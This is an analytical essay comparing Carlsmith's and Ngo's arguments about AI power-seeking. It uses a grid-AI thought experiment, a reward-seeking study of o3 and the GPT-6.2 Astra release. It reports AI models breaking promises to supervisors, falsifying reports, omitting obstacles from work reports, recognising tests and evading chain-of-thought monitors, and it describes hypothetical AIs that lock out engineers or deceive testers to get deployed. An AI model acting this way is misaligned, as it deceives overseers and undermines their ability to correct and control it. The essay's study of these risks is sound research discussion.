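OpenAI's mathematics results come closer to a direct comparison with the best people, because some of the problems were ones those people had failed to solve. On 6 October 2026 the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's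 *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

This kind of success less obviously brings "significant power in today's world." Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, which covers mathematics, but a theorem about approximation gives its discoverer much less immediate power than access to a company's network does. Hacking is therefore the better example of a task that brings power, although mathematics better shows AI outperforming the best humans.

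The evidence suggests that AI has met the capability condition in C1 or is very close to it. The rest of C1 also looks likely. A model that breaks into an unfamiliar network must make plans, carry them out and revise them when they fail, which is agentic planning by Carlsmith's standard. Strategic awareness is harder to establish. Models can discuss what an AI could do with more computing power, but Carlsmith requires a system to use that knowledge in its own plans, and neither the cyber range nor the mathematics tested this.

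N1 remains a forecast, though the mathematics offers it some support. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which looks more like general mathematical ability than separate training for each problem. But the model made progress on fewer than one in ten of them, and all the problems were in one field. N1 requires AI to be much better than humans at understanding the world in general, including the parts where nobody can check an answer with a proof. The results also don't change the case for N2, because solving problems on request does not require goals of one's own.

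### The date and the cost

Unlike N1, C1 has a deadline. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 accepts N1 but may reject C1, if she thinks even APS systems will take until then. The deadline also makes Carlsmith's 65% for C1 hard to compare with Ngo's high confidence in N1, because Ngo is more confident about a more demanding achievement but gives it unlimited time.

The deadline also affects the later premises. If APS systems first became feasible in 2065, their deployment, more than a trillion dollars of damage and people's permanent loss of power would all have to happen within five years. Some of the doubt about C4 and C5 may therefore be about timing. Carlsmith says his probabilities would be higher if he used a later date, or if he assumed from the start that people develop sufficiently advanced systems.

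The evidence of 2026 makes this more than a technicality. If C1 is now true, the simplest adjustment to the April 2021 estimate is to replace 65% with 100% and keep the other five numbers:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079, or about 8%.

This is probably too simple. Carlsmith chose those five numbers without knowing when APS systems would arrive, and an arrival in 2026 leaves 44 years for the remaining steps. It also removes a reason for optimism about C3, since he had noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on controlling AI systems' objectives. But systems that barely meet the threshold may be weak enough for people to correct, which would give the world more practice before stronger systems arrive. The first two considerations point to a figure above 8% and the last to a lower one, and we can't tell from the mathematics of the argument which matters more.

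The cost condition makes less difference. C1 requires APS systems to be financially feasible, so a machine that would cost the world's entire annual output would not count. N1 has no cost condition and doesn't need one, because people will not build what nobody can afford. The condition matters in C1 because C1 is only about what is possible, and without the condition a purely theoretical possibility would make the premise true. By late 2026 companies were already selling models like GPT-6.2 Astra, so systems of that kind are financially feasible.

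### What each author assumes about prevention

Ngo's "significant chance" applies only if nobody makes a concerted effort at prevention, whereas Carlsmith's 5% already allows for the efforts he expected. If E stands for a concerted effort, the overall probability of catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(E) × P(catastrophe | E) + P(no E) × P(catastrophe | no E).

Ngo's claim concerns only the chance of catastrophe without a concerted effort, while Carlsmith estimates the total chance, with or without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerted effort is 80% likely, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1% with it and 21% without it. The total is 0.8% + 4.2% = 5%. Someone with these estimates could accept both Ngo's claim that the chance is significant without an effort and Carlsmith's total.

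Carlsmith accounts for prevention in several premises. Under C2, he notes that the danger of APS systems might lead developers to prefer other kinds of AI. Under C3, he expects regulation, legal liability and public backlash to make it less attractive to deploy a system whose safety is in doubt. C4 and C5 include responses to warning shots and large disasters. He also expects a world with APS systems to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and containing bad behaviour by AI, partly with the help of other AI systems.

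Carlsmith's 5% estimate already accounts for what governments will do, so halving it because they will surely act would count their actions twice. A reader who thinks he underestimated governments should instead change the probabilities of the premises that their actions affect. With Ngo's argument, the same reader can leave the conclusion as it is and estimate separately how likely a concerted effort is and how well it would work.

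Ngo's "significant chance" and Carlsmith's 5% can be compared only roughly, because Ngo sets aside concerted effort, and many of the precautions Carlsmith expects are not concerted. For example, a company might test its product because it fears lawsuits. Ngo doesn't say whether he sets aside this ordinary caution too or takes it for granted. If he takes it for granted, his "significant chance" already allows for some of the same precautions as Carlsmith's 5%, and the gap between their claims is smaller than it looks.

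### Hadshar's version of Carlsmith's premises

In an appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at AI Impacts, similarly compares her own restatement of the argument with Carlsmith's six premises. She warns that her claims and his premises are closely related but not identical.

She splits C1 into four preconditions, on timelines, capabilities, goal-directedness and situational awareness. C2 has no counterpart. C3 becomes a general claim that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals, and she gives two ways this could happen. In specification gaming, a system learns the goal its designers specified, but that goal differs from what they wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it after deployment. C4, C5 and C6 each have one counterpart, on power-seeking,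 disempowerment and existential catastrophe, though her four-part summary merges the last two under "existential consequences".

Splitting C1 is useful because evidence can bear on one precondition without bearing on the others. The Zero Energy result, for example, is strong evidence about capabilities but weak evidence about situational awareness. Her division of C3 is less useful for evaluating that premise. It explains how misaligned goals might arise, but nothing in her version corresponds to the condition that dangerous systems should be much easier to build than safe ones and still look attractive to deploy.

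Several of her changes bring Carlsmith's argument closer to Ngo's. Her timelines claim is that people will develop the relevant systems "in the not-too-distant future", so she predicts that they will be built, as in N1, and drops both the 2070 deadline and the cost condition. Her goal-directed systems pursue goals consistently over long periods, which is closer to N2 than to Carlsmith's agentic planning. She treats goal-directedness and agentic planning as the same thing, but Carlsmith says explicitly that the objectives need not be long-term. Her misalignment claim resembles N3 more than C3, for the reason just given. Her capabilities claim differs from both authors' because it requires performance at or above human level on many important tasks. That is broader than Carlsmith's single set of tasks, but it requires less skill at each task and is far below superintelligence.

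Hadshar's claims about misalignment and power-seeking, like Carlsmith's C4, apply to "some" capable systems, whereas Ngo's premises concern "those AIs" without qualification. If most advanced AIs were well-behaved and a few were not, that would easily satisfy Hadshar's misalignment claim but fit N3 poorly.

Incentives can matter to Ngo's argument even though it has no premise corresponding to C2. If Ngo predicts that people will develop the systems, the argument doesn't need a separate premise about why they would want to. Carlsmith also omits C2 from a three-premise version in his appendix, where he gives the alignment premise a slightly lower probability. He explains that without strong incentives to build APS systems, it is harder for a dangerous one to look attractive enough to deploy.

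## A misaligned power grid: goals, scale and power-seeking

C1 requires an AI that makes plans, whereas N2 also requires its goals to be large in scale. This affects how each argument connects having the wrong goals to seeking power. A small example from Carlsmith helps show where the arguments differ.

An AI runs an electrical grid, and its designers intend it to supply two towns, A and B. During certain kinds of storm, it sends electricity only to town A. This behaviour is misaligned because the designers didn't intend it and it results from a problem with the AI's objectives.

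The AI is not seeking power, though. It does not try to gain influence it lacks, or to keep influence that people want to take away. The blackout may do a lot of harm, but Carlsmith does not think it threatens humanity's whole future. The AI can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it will not resist when the engineers step in.

### Four versions of the grid

Carlsmith mentions two kinds of behaviour that would count as power-seeking. The AI might hack into other computers to work out better ways of getting electricity to town A, or it might resist the engineers' efforts to take control of the grid away from it. Suppose that in one version of the case the AI only hacks, and in a second it does both, but in each it stops when the storm is over. In a third version, which goes beyond Carlsmith's text, the AI wants town A never to lose electricity again and seeks whatever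 power will help.

We assume that every version is capable enough for N1 and C1. The premises are about AI in general, so no single system can make them true, but we can ask whether each version is the kind of system a premise describes. For C3, that means a system that looks attractive to deploy but will seek power later. The example can't show whether a safe grid would be much harder to build.

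| What the AI does | N2 | N3 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts off town B in certain storms | No, its goal is small | Wrong goal, but not a large-scale one | No, it does not seek power | No |
| Also hacks into other computers until the storm ends | No | As above | Yes, if it looked safe in testing | No, the damage is too small |
| Also locks the engineers out until the storm ends | No | As above | Yes, on the same condition | Only if many such systems do enough damage together |
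| Seeks lasting power so that town A never loses electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the damage is large enough |

The entries for C3 depend partly on the weather, because an AI that would lock out its engineers during a certain kind of storm is still practically PS-aligned if no such storm ever occurs.

The AI that locks the engineers out shows where the two arguments differ. Suppose copies of it run thousands of grids, and a bad winter leads them to lock out their engineers and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. C4 is then true, although none of the copies has a goal that extends beyond the end of its storm. Someone who believes AIs will only ever have small, short-lived goals can therefore reject N2 but may still have to accept C4.

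### Where power-seeking enters each argument

None of Ngo's premises states outright that AIs will seek power. Power-seeking is instead implied by how he describes the agents in N2. Their goals must be large-scale enough for power to help, and *AGI safety from first principles* adds that they must identify and pursue instrumental goals even when this leads to extreme outcomes. Ngo uses the six traits of agency to describe such agents. A reader who accepts N2 has therefore accepted much of the case for power-seeking before reaching N3, which concerns whether the agents' goals are bad.

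Carlsmith instead states instrumental convergence as a separate hypothesis. Suppose an APS system is less than fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behaviour comes from strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives. Carlsmith thinks we should then expect, in general and by default, that it will also be less than fully PS-aligned, meaning that in some physically possible situation it would seek power its designers didn't intend it to have. His reason is that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one that leads to an outcome it prefers.

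The instrumental convergence hypothesis supports C3 and C4, though it is not one of the six premises. The support is incomplete because C3 concerns the situations a system will actually face after deployment, whereas the hypothesis covers every physically possible situation. If developers could reliably keep their systems out of the dangerous situations, C3 could be false even if the hypothesis were true.

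Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment as an early sign of this tendency. OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers then learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away.

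Staying out of sight in a simulated room is a small-scale goal, so the experiment suggests that AIs can learn to control resources without the large-scale goals that Ngo's argument requires. But it is weak evidence about power over people. Carlsmith admits that it isn't clear how much planning these AIs did, and their trainers didn't try to discourage them from seizing resources.

### Whether the goals have to be large-scale

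Carlsmith does not require long-term objectives, but in discussing how to control an AI's objectives, he describes AIs that plan for the long term as the most typical dangerous kind. They have more time to gain and use power, and more reason to put off what they want, for example by behaving well for a while to get deployed. A "myopic" agent, one that cares only about the near future, has weaker incentives to deceive people or gather resources, because the benefits would often come too late.

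Developers might therefore try to build only myopic agents. Carlsmith thinks this could help, and that myopia may be easier to instil and check for than most properties of an objective. But he notes that people will want to automate long-term work, such as running factories and managing scientific experiments, and that training on tasks with many steps may produce agents that look further ahead than their developers intended.

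Carlsmith is more explicit in a later essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He writes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work, and says that the typical kind of dangerous power-seeking requires, among other things, an adequate time horizon. The AI must care about the consequences of its actions far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would be very helpful.

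How far ahead an AI's goals must look before power is worth seeking depends on how fast the AI works. If a grid AI could break into other companies' computers in about five hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with the Zero Energy network, it would have plenty of time to use them during a two-day storm but not during a two-hour one. As AIs get faster, even short-term goals can make power worth seeking.

Carlsmith's argument therefore needs some condition on time, but a weaker one than Ngo's. It matters most for C5, which requires people to lose power permanently. As Carlsmith notes, a short-sighted agent is more likely to give up power once it has finished with it. A grid AI that returns control when the wind drops, for example, would not meet C5.

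Even so, a permanent loss of power might not require any agent with long-term goals. Ngo points out that humans took over the world without anyone planning over centuries, because many individuals each expanded their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield. He suggests that competition within a group of AIs could make its members seek influence in the short term. If many AIs expanded their influence in this way at our expense, C5 could come true even if N2 were false, which also counts against treating N2 as necessary for Ngo's own conclusion.

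Doubt that AIs will have large-scale goals is therefore a direct objection to N2, and so to Ngo's argument as he states it. In Carlsmith's argument, the same doubt is a reason to lower the probabilities of C3 and C4 somewhat, and that of C5 rather more, but it does not refute any of these premises.

### Ngo's doubts about large-scale goals

Ngo himself thinks superintelligent AIs might be even less focused on large-scale goals than humans are. They might have small-scale goals, goals that consist of following rules, or no goals of their own. He also doesn't think human behaviour settles the matter, because evolution gave people a direct drive towards power. This makes it hard to tell how much of their power-seeking comes from working out that power would be useful.

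Ngo argues that an agent could develop large-scale goals because its goals depend on its concepts, and if those concepts extend to new circumstances, so will the goals. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes towards simulated objects to the corresponding objects in the much larger real world. Agents that competed with each other in a small setting might still want to outcompete each other at a very large scale.

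The grid AI could generalise in more than one way. If it trained on simulated storms that each lasted a night, it might have learned to keep town A supplied for the current night, or to keep it supplied indefinitely. Both goals would produce the same behaviour in training.

Ngo told one reader that "large-scale" may be a bad name for what he had in mind, because scale also depends on how the agent thinks about its goal. If putting a cup on a table somehow required bringing about world peace, a person who wanted to do it would decide that something very odd had happened and give up. Ngo thought an AI might be just as sensible about a task like managing a factory, but he was unsure which way of thinking training would produce by default. This makes N2 harder to judge, because we can't tell from a description of an AI's task whether its goal is large-scale in his sense.

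### Objections to instrumental convergence

One objection is that training might remove power-seeking plans even if it leaves other problems in place. Carlsmith imagines a version of the grid AI that is an APS system and plans how to send electricity only to town A, but never considers power-seeking plans. He accepts that such a system is possible, and that training will presumably select strongly against power-seeking that people can observe. He would call it great news if such systems turned out to be easy to build.

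Carlsmith doubts that it will be so easy to keep the grid AI from seeking power. The AI would have to understand what more power would do for it and consistently ignore this when making plans, which he calls "a delicate dance". Most people rarely consider murder, but this isn't a close parallel, since murder would rarely help them get what they want, partly because they object to it. He expects people to consider it much more often in situations where it regularly serves their goals.

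A related possibility is that the grid AI considers seeking power but gives such plans a very low score. Carlsmith thinks building such a system may be about as hard as giving an AI good objectives in general.

Other critics point out that many people are not especially interested in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on their circumstances as well as their goals. Most people have roughly the same abilities as those around them, and laws and ethical beliefs restrain them. Few try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort would probably be wasted, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI that could gain power that easily might behave quite differently from an ordinary person.

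The opposite objection is that humans do seek power, but only because evolution selected for it. Carlsmith replies that his argument relies only on the usefulness of power, not on an inference from human ambition to AIs. He finds a stronger version of the objection more interesting, which is that evolution wasn't aimed at preventing power-seeking, whereas AI developers can try to prevent it. That again raises the question of how well training can remove it.

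Carlsmith's later essay adds a difficulty that his 2021 replies did not fully address. He now holds that for an AI to seek power, it must prefer its best plan for gaining power to its best alternative overall, so the usefulness of power is not enough. The grid AI might prefer an alternative because its attempt could fail and leave it with no control of the grid, because it dislikes what it would have to do, or because it could supply town A almost as well with the computers it already has.

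These considerations matter much less for an AI that can take over the world easily and in many ways. It has little to fear from failure and can choose a method it doesn't object to. Such an AI is easier to imagine under N1 than under C1. Because Carlsmith sets a low threshold for capability, instrumental convergence gives him less support than it would if his premises required superintelligence.

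### A model that aims to please its grader

Training can also give a model the goal of earning high scores. A grid AI with that goal might supply both towns when it expected someone to check and neglect town B otherwise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested versions of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, for this kind of tendency. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

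A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise, because it behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which OpenAI's grader rewards one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is the behaviour in question and R is how often a copy shows it, the measure is

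R(grader wants f, leadership wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, leadership wants f).

The result is positive if the model tends to side with the grader and negative if it tends to side with the leadership. The researchers didn't state the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or realise it was taking a test.

They first tried the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

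They then applied it to four versions of o3, saved at successive points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from the grader's scores. This training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions chose the grader's preferred option more often on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the increase was weaker and less consistent on some sets. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little across versions.

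Another test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
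| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the striking change is how honest it became once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

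The evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may also have changed beliefs they weren't meant to change. But an unintended difference between the documents about the grader and those about the leadership would not explain why the gap grew, because both versions of o3 trained on the same documents.

By Carlsmith's definitions, the broken promises look like misaligned behaviour and may be a minor case of power-seeking, since his examples include gaining unauthorised capabilities. But the model uses the forbidden tool only to finish an exercise, much as the grid AI uses other people's computers only until the storm ends. Nothing in the experiment comes near the level of damage in C4.

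The study offers more support for C3. A reward-seeking model may do well in safety tests because it does whatever it thinks will be rewarded, which would make it attractive to deploy. Højmark and colleagues add that further training may not remove the tendency, because a model that predicts the grader correctly already gets high scores. This is a reason to doubt that training will eliminate power-seeking plans. If engineers penalised a grid AI for resisting shutdown, it might learn to comply only when it expected a penalty. However, the results don't show that a safe model would be much harder to build, since these versions of o3 had no safety training.

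For Ngo, a model that puts its grader's approval ahead of its developers' wishes has a misaligned goal, but whether it fits N2 depends on why it wants approval. If it wants only a high score on the current task, its goal is small-scale. That goal could still generalise into wanting as much approval as possible for as long as possible, which would make control over the grader very useful. The model may instead seek approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself or gaining influence later. In that case it is already planning beyond the current task, as the agents in N2 do. The experiment can't distinguish these motives, because under each of them the model's behaviour would change with its beliefs about the grader.

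## Superhuman chimpanzees in a laboratory: incentives to deploy

A model that behaves well only for its grader does little harm until someone deploys it. Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to explain why people might deploy such a model even if they suspected it was dangerous.

Scientists use genetic engineering to create a new species of chimpanzee that is much more intelligent than humans. They confine the chimps to a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for low-stakes intellectual tasks. It becomes clear that, with the right rewards, the chimps would also design vaccines, cancer cures and clean energy technology, or devise strategies for armies, politicians and companies. But they don't value being helpful for its own sake, and they would seize power if it got them more food and entertainment.

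Suppose a pandemic like Covid-19 breaks out, and everyone knows that the chimps could quickly design a vaccine. Carlsmith expects strong pressure to let them do it. The chimps could also help someone win a Senate race or make a billion dollars, and a candidate who refused their help might lose to one who accepted it. As people used the chimps for more purposes, the chimps would have opportunities they never had in the laboratory, and some of these would give them a reason to seek power.

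The chimps may at first cooperate sincerely, because in the laboratory that is the best way to get food, so they don't need to fool anyone. Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it has real-world influence, even if only because humans follow its instructions. A chimp is therefore already deployed if an army carries out its battle plan, even if the chimp never leaves the building.

### Building agents and releasing them

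Carlsmith's story begins with the chimps already in existence, so it explains why people would use them but not why anyone created them. An incentive to create something doesn't always come with an incentive to use it. A laboratory might have good reasons to create a dangerous virus, such as testing vaccines against it, but no reason to release it. Scientists might also create the chimps out of curiosity and find a strong reason to use them only when the pandemic starts.

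In Carlsmith's introduction, C2 covers incentives to "build and deploy", but the later version covers only incentives to "build". The narrower wording makes the argument tidier, because the incentive to deploy comes up again in C3, which concerns dangerous systems that are "superficially attractive to deploy", and affects C4, which concerns "deployed" systems. The table shows where each step of the chimp story would fall.

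| Step in the story | Power-seeking argument | Second-species argument |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong reasons to create the chimps | C2 | No premise, but a reason for N2 |
| Loyal chimps are much harder to create than disloyal ones that people would still want to use | C3 | N3 covers the disloyalty, but no premise covers the temptation |
| People use the chimps, and some seek power and do great damage | C4 | Part of N4 |

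C2 would be false if ordinary software could design the vaccine just as well. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, since tasks like translation and classifying proteins don't seem to need an agent. He expects agents anyway, mainly because they are useful. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who observes that we want to be at our destination, not to get good advice from Google Maps about which route to drive. Even a system that only makes predictions might do better if it could plan which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. People could check each step, but the faster the systems get, the more this will hold them back.

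Agents might also appear without anyone trying to build them. Carlsmith suggests that a system trained to predict text could learn to plan, and that its designers might not be able to tell. He gives this possibility less weight than the usefulness of agents, and he would be substantially comforted to learn that AI systems that aren't agents could do the same work.

His probabilities suggest how far the incentive to build affects the incentive to release. He gives C3 a probability of 40%, assuming that strong incentives to build APS systems exist. In his three-premise version, which drops that assumption, he gives the alignment premise 35%. He thinks strong incentives are 80% likely, so if x is the probability of C3 without them,

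0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × x = 35%, which gives x = 15%.

He rounded these numbers, so the 15% is approximate, but it fits his view that dangerous systems look less attractive to deploy when there is little reason to build them.

### How a developer decides

Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy a system that is in fact practically PS-misaligned. His simple model of the decision has two parts, which are what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment, and the costs and benefits they expect if it is aligned or misaligned. He presents it as a diagram, but it also fits in a formula:

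V = (1 − m) × B + m × (S − L)

Here V is the value the developer places on deploying the system, and m is the developer's probability that the system is practically PS-misaligned. B is the benefit of deploying an aligned system, S is the benefit the developer would still get from a misaligned one, and L is the loss the developer would suffer from the misalignment. The developer deploys the system if V is greater than the value of the alternatives, such as running more tests or retraining the system. Like the diagram, the formula leaves out the ordinary costs of deploying an aligned system.

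Carlsmith's list of the benefits of deployment includes profit, power, prestige, the thrill of discovery, help with social problems, and keeping up with a competitor or deploying first. Many of these don't depend on the system being aligned. A system that will seek power in five years may make a great deal of money before then, and its developer may expect to contain any trouble. The developer has to weigh these benefits against lost sales, lawsuits, regulation, danger to its own staff and their families, and whatever concern it has for everyone else.

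Misalignment may cost the developer much less than it costs the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a system brings $10 billion whether or not it is aligned, and that misalignment would cost the developer $50 billion and the world as a whole $1 trillion. If the alternative is worth nothing, deployment has positive expected value for the developer as long as m is below 20%. For the world, counting the same $10 billion as the benefit, it does so only if m is below 1%. At 5%, the developer therefore has good reason to deploy a system that everyone else has good reason to object to.

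Economists call such harms to others externalities, and Carlsmith compares them to those of carbon emissions. But people who release a dangerous AI might themselves die as a result, which should make them more careful than someone running a coal plant. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because one release may add only slightly to the total risk, and people have often risked their lives for glory, military victory or a scientific discovery.

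Competition discourages caution, because a developer that spends an extra six months on safety may lose its lead. If it cuts the six months to three, its rivals have a reason to cut their own safety work, and so on. Carlsmith warns against assuming that this will happen just because a model predicts it. Drug companies also race to be first, but they have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market set a minimum standard.

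The number of developers matters too. If n developers each have a probability q of deploying a dangerous system, and their decisions are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 20 developers at 5% each, this comes to 64%. The decisions won't be independent, since if alignment is easy it will probably be easy for everyone, and that correlation can lower the figure. Another problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The first developer to release a powerful system may likewise be the one that most overestimated its safety.

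Deception affects the decision through m. An AI that wants to be deployed so that it can achieve more of its goals has a reason to do well in tests, whatever those goals are. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its system is aligned, and that an aligned system would pass the tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass should raise the developer's confidence to 95%. If a misaligned system would pass 90% of the time because it can recognise the tests, a pass should raise that confidence only to 81%.

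Carlsmith was unsure how common such deception would be. The system would have to care about the future, benefit from deployment and escape detection, and he expected developers to be watching for deception. He also expected early attempts to be as easy to spot as a child's lies, but practice at spotting those would not prepare developers to catch deception by a system much cleverer than they are.

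### Economic pressure in Ngo's argument

Ngo has no premise about incentives, but economic pressure comes up in his reasons for N2 and again in his discussion of N4. Under N2, *AGI safety from first principles* compares a system that only answers questions accurately with one that has the goal of helping its users understand the world. The second might be much more useful, so Ngo expects the market to favour agents. This pushes developers away from the order he says most safety researchers would probably prefer, which is to develop less agentic AGIs first and use them to help align the more agentic ones.

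The pressure to release AIs appears only under N4. Developers could run an AGI on secure hardware and allow it only approved actions, such as answering questions, which is roughly how the chimps live before the pandemic. Ngo thinks this would be significantly safer but is less likely in a competitive market. In 2020 he found it more plausible that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone. He also expected strong short-term economic incentives to ignore a lack of safety guarantees.

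One reader commented on *AGI safety from first principles* that Ngo was too quick to picture humans against AIs. The reader expected people to use AGIs against each other, and to rush to deploy them and remove their constraints for fear that an enemy would do so first. Carlsmith's chimps, who can offer their users military dominance, would create the same temptation. This is a reason to worry more about N4, but Ngo's argument has no separate premise about incentives to deploy.

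An advantage of Ngo's approach is that N2 doesn't depend on economic pressure alone. If companies turned out not to want agents, N2 would become less likely, but it could still be true because training in open-ended environments might produce agents anyway. The same discovery could make C2 false, and Carlsmith's argument as stated would then fail, although he accepts that a catastrophe could still happen.

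The disadvantage is that the decision to release an AI gets no probability of its own. If the chimps wanted to rule the world rather than eat well, and nobody ever let them influence anything outside the laboratory, they would be more intelligent than humans and have large-scale, misaligned goals, as N1 to N3 require, but they would do no harm. Someone who expects developers to be that careful can only reflect this by lowering her probability for N4, which also depends on her views on the speed of AI progress and on international politics.

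Carlsmith's premises let her locate her doubts more precisely. Suppose she expects strict liability laws to discourage companies from releasing risky systems. That hardly affects the "build" version of C2, but it is a good reason to lower her probability for C3, because fewer dangerous systems will look attractive to release. But when she then judges C4, she has to assume that some of them look attractive despite the laws.

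### Whether unsafe products sell

The obvious objection is that unsafe products don't sell. Carlsmith notes that if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, we would expect people not to fly, rather than to die constantly in crashes. He expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, perhaps even safer than they need to be. Safety failures are also expensive for companies. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

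Carlsmith accepts much of the objection, which is why C3 concerns only systems that look attractive to deploy. He thinks even irresponsible developers will test their systems extensively. But he replies that buyers pay for the good behaviour they can see, and the systems he worries about will show plenty of it. The chimpanzees, for example, would work very well as a product until they found a better way of getting food.

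The objection is strongest when failures are frequent, visible and easy to trace to the manufacturer, as plane crashes are. Passengers and regulators can learn from each crash before the next plane takes off. The objection is weaker when a system behaves well for years and then fails in a situation nobody tested, although warning shots might give buyers some of the information they lack.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

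OpenAI's recent products offer evidence for both the objection and the reply. The announcement of its earlier model, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the model as the company's most aligned and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. One test measured how often models went beyond what they were authorised to do when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI evidently thought alignment would help sell the model.

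On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for demanding professional work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Astra's price per word was also 20% lower than its predecessor's. The new price matched that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which had also come down by 20% (Willison, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026). The two companies are competing closely, though matching prices don't show that either has neglected safety.

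On the same day, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the models' tests and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its main findings. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI placed both models in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity and said it had given them its strongest safeguards yet.

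Some of this supports the objection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its cyber safeguards even though it expected them to interfere with some customers' legitimate security work, accepting a slightly less useful product to reduce the danger. It also adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, after finding that their safeguards had become easier to bypass.

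But OpenAI released the models with problems that it knew about and disclosed, which is closer to what Carlsmith expects. The problems also differ in how much they matter to customers. Someone who pays for a report wants to know if a file was missing, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes added instructions in its coding tool, Codex, that make such omissions much rarer. A model that recognises tests or evades monitors causes most customers no trouble, so OpenAI has less commercial reason to fix those problems. Mowshowitz sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix the evasion of monitors, although he thinks that, for now, monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage.

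He also argues that it is a bad sign if a new model only matches its predecessor's score on alignment tests. He expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve, so the new model may be less safe than the old one. As the earlier calculation about deception shows, if GPT-6.2 Astra is better at recognising tests, its good results should reassure OpenAI less than the same results from an older model.

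None of this shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is practically PS-misaligned, so the release doesn't confirm C3 or C4. It is much better evidence for C2, since OpenAI is selling a system that plans and carries out long projects, and a close competitor is selling a similar one at the same price. If C1 and C2 are both true by now, and Carlsmith's other numbers stay the same, his total becomes

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or about 10%.

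The release also makes building harder to distinguish from deploying. OpenAI had been using the models internally, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model that helps develop its successors may have considerable influence on the world before any customer can buy it. It is hard to say whether such a model is already deployed under Carlsmith's definition, and he admits that deployment is often gradual.

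### A proposal for agreed limits

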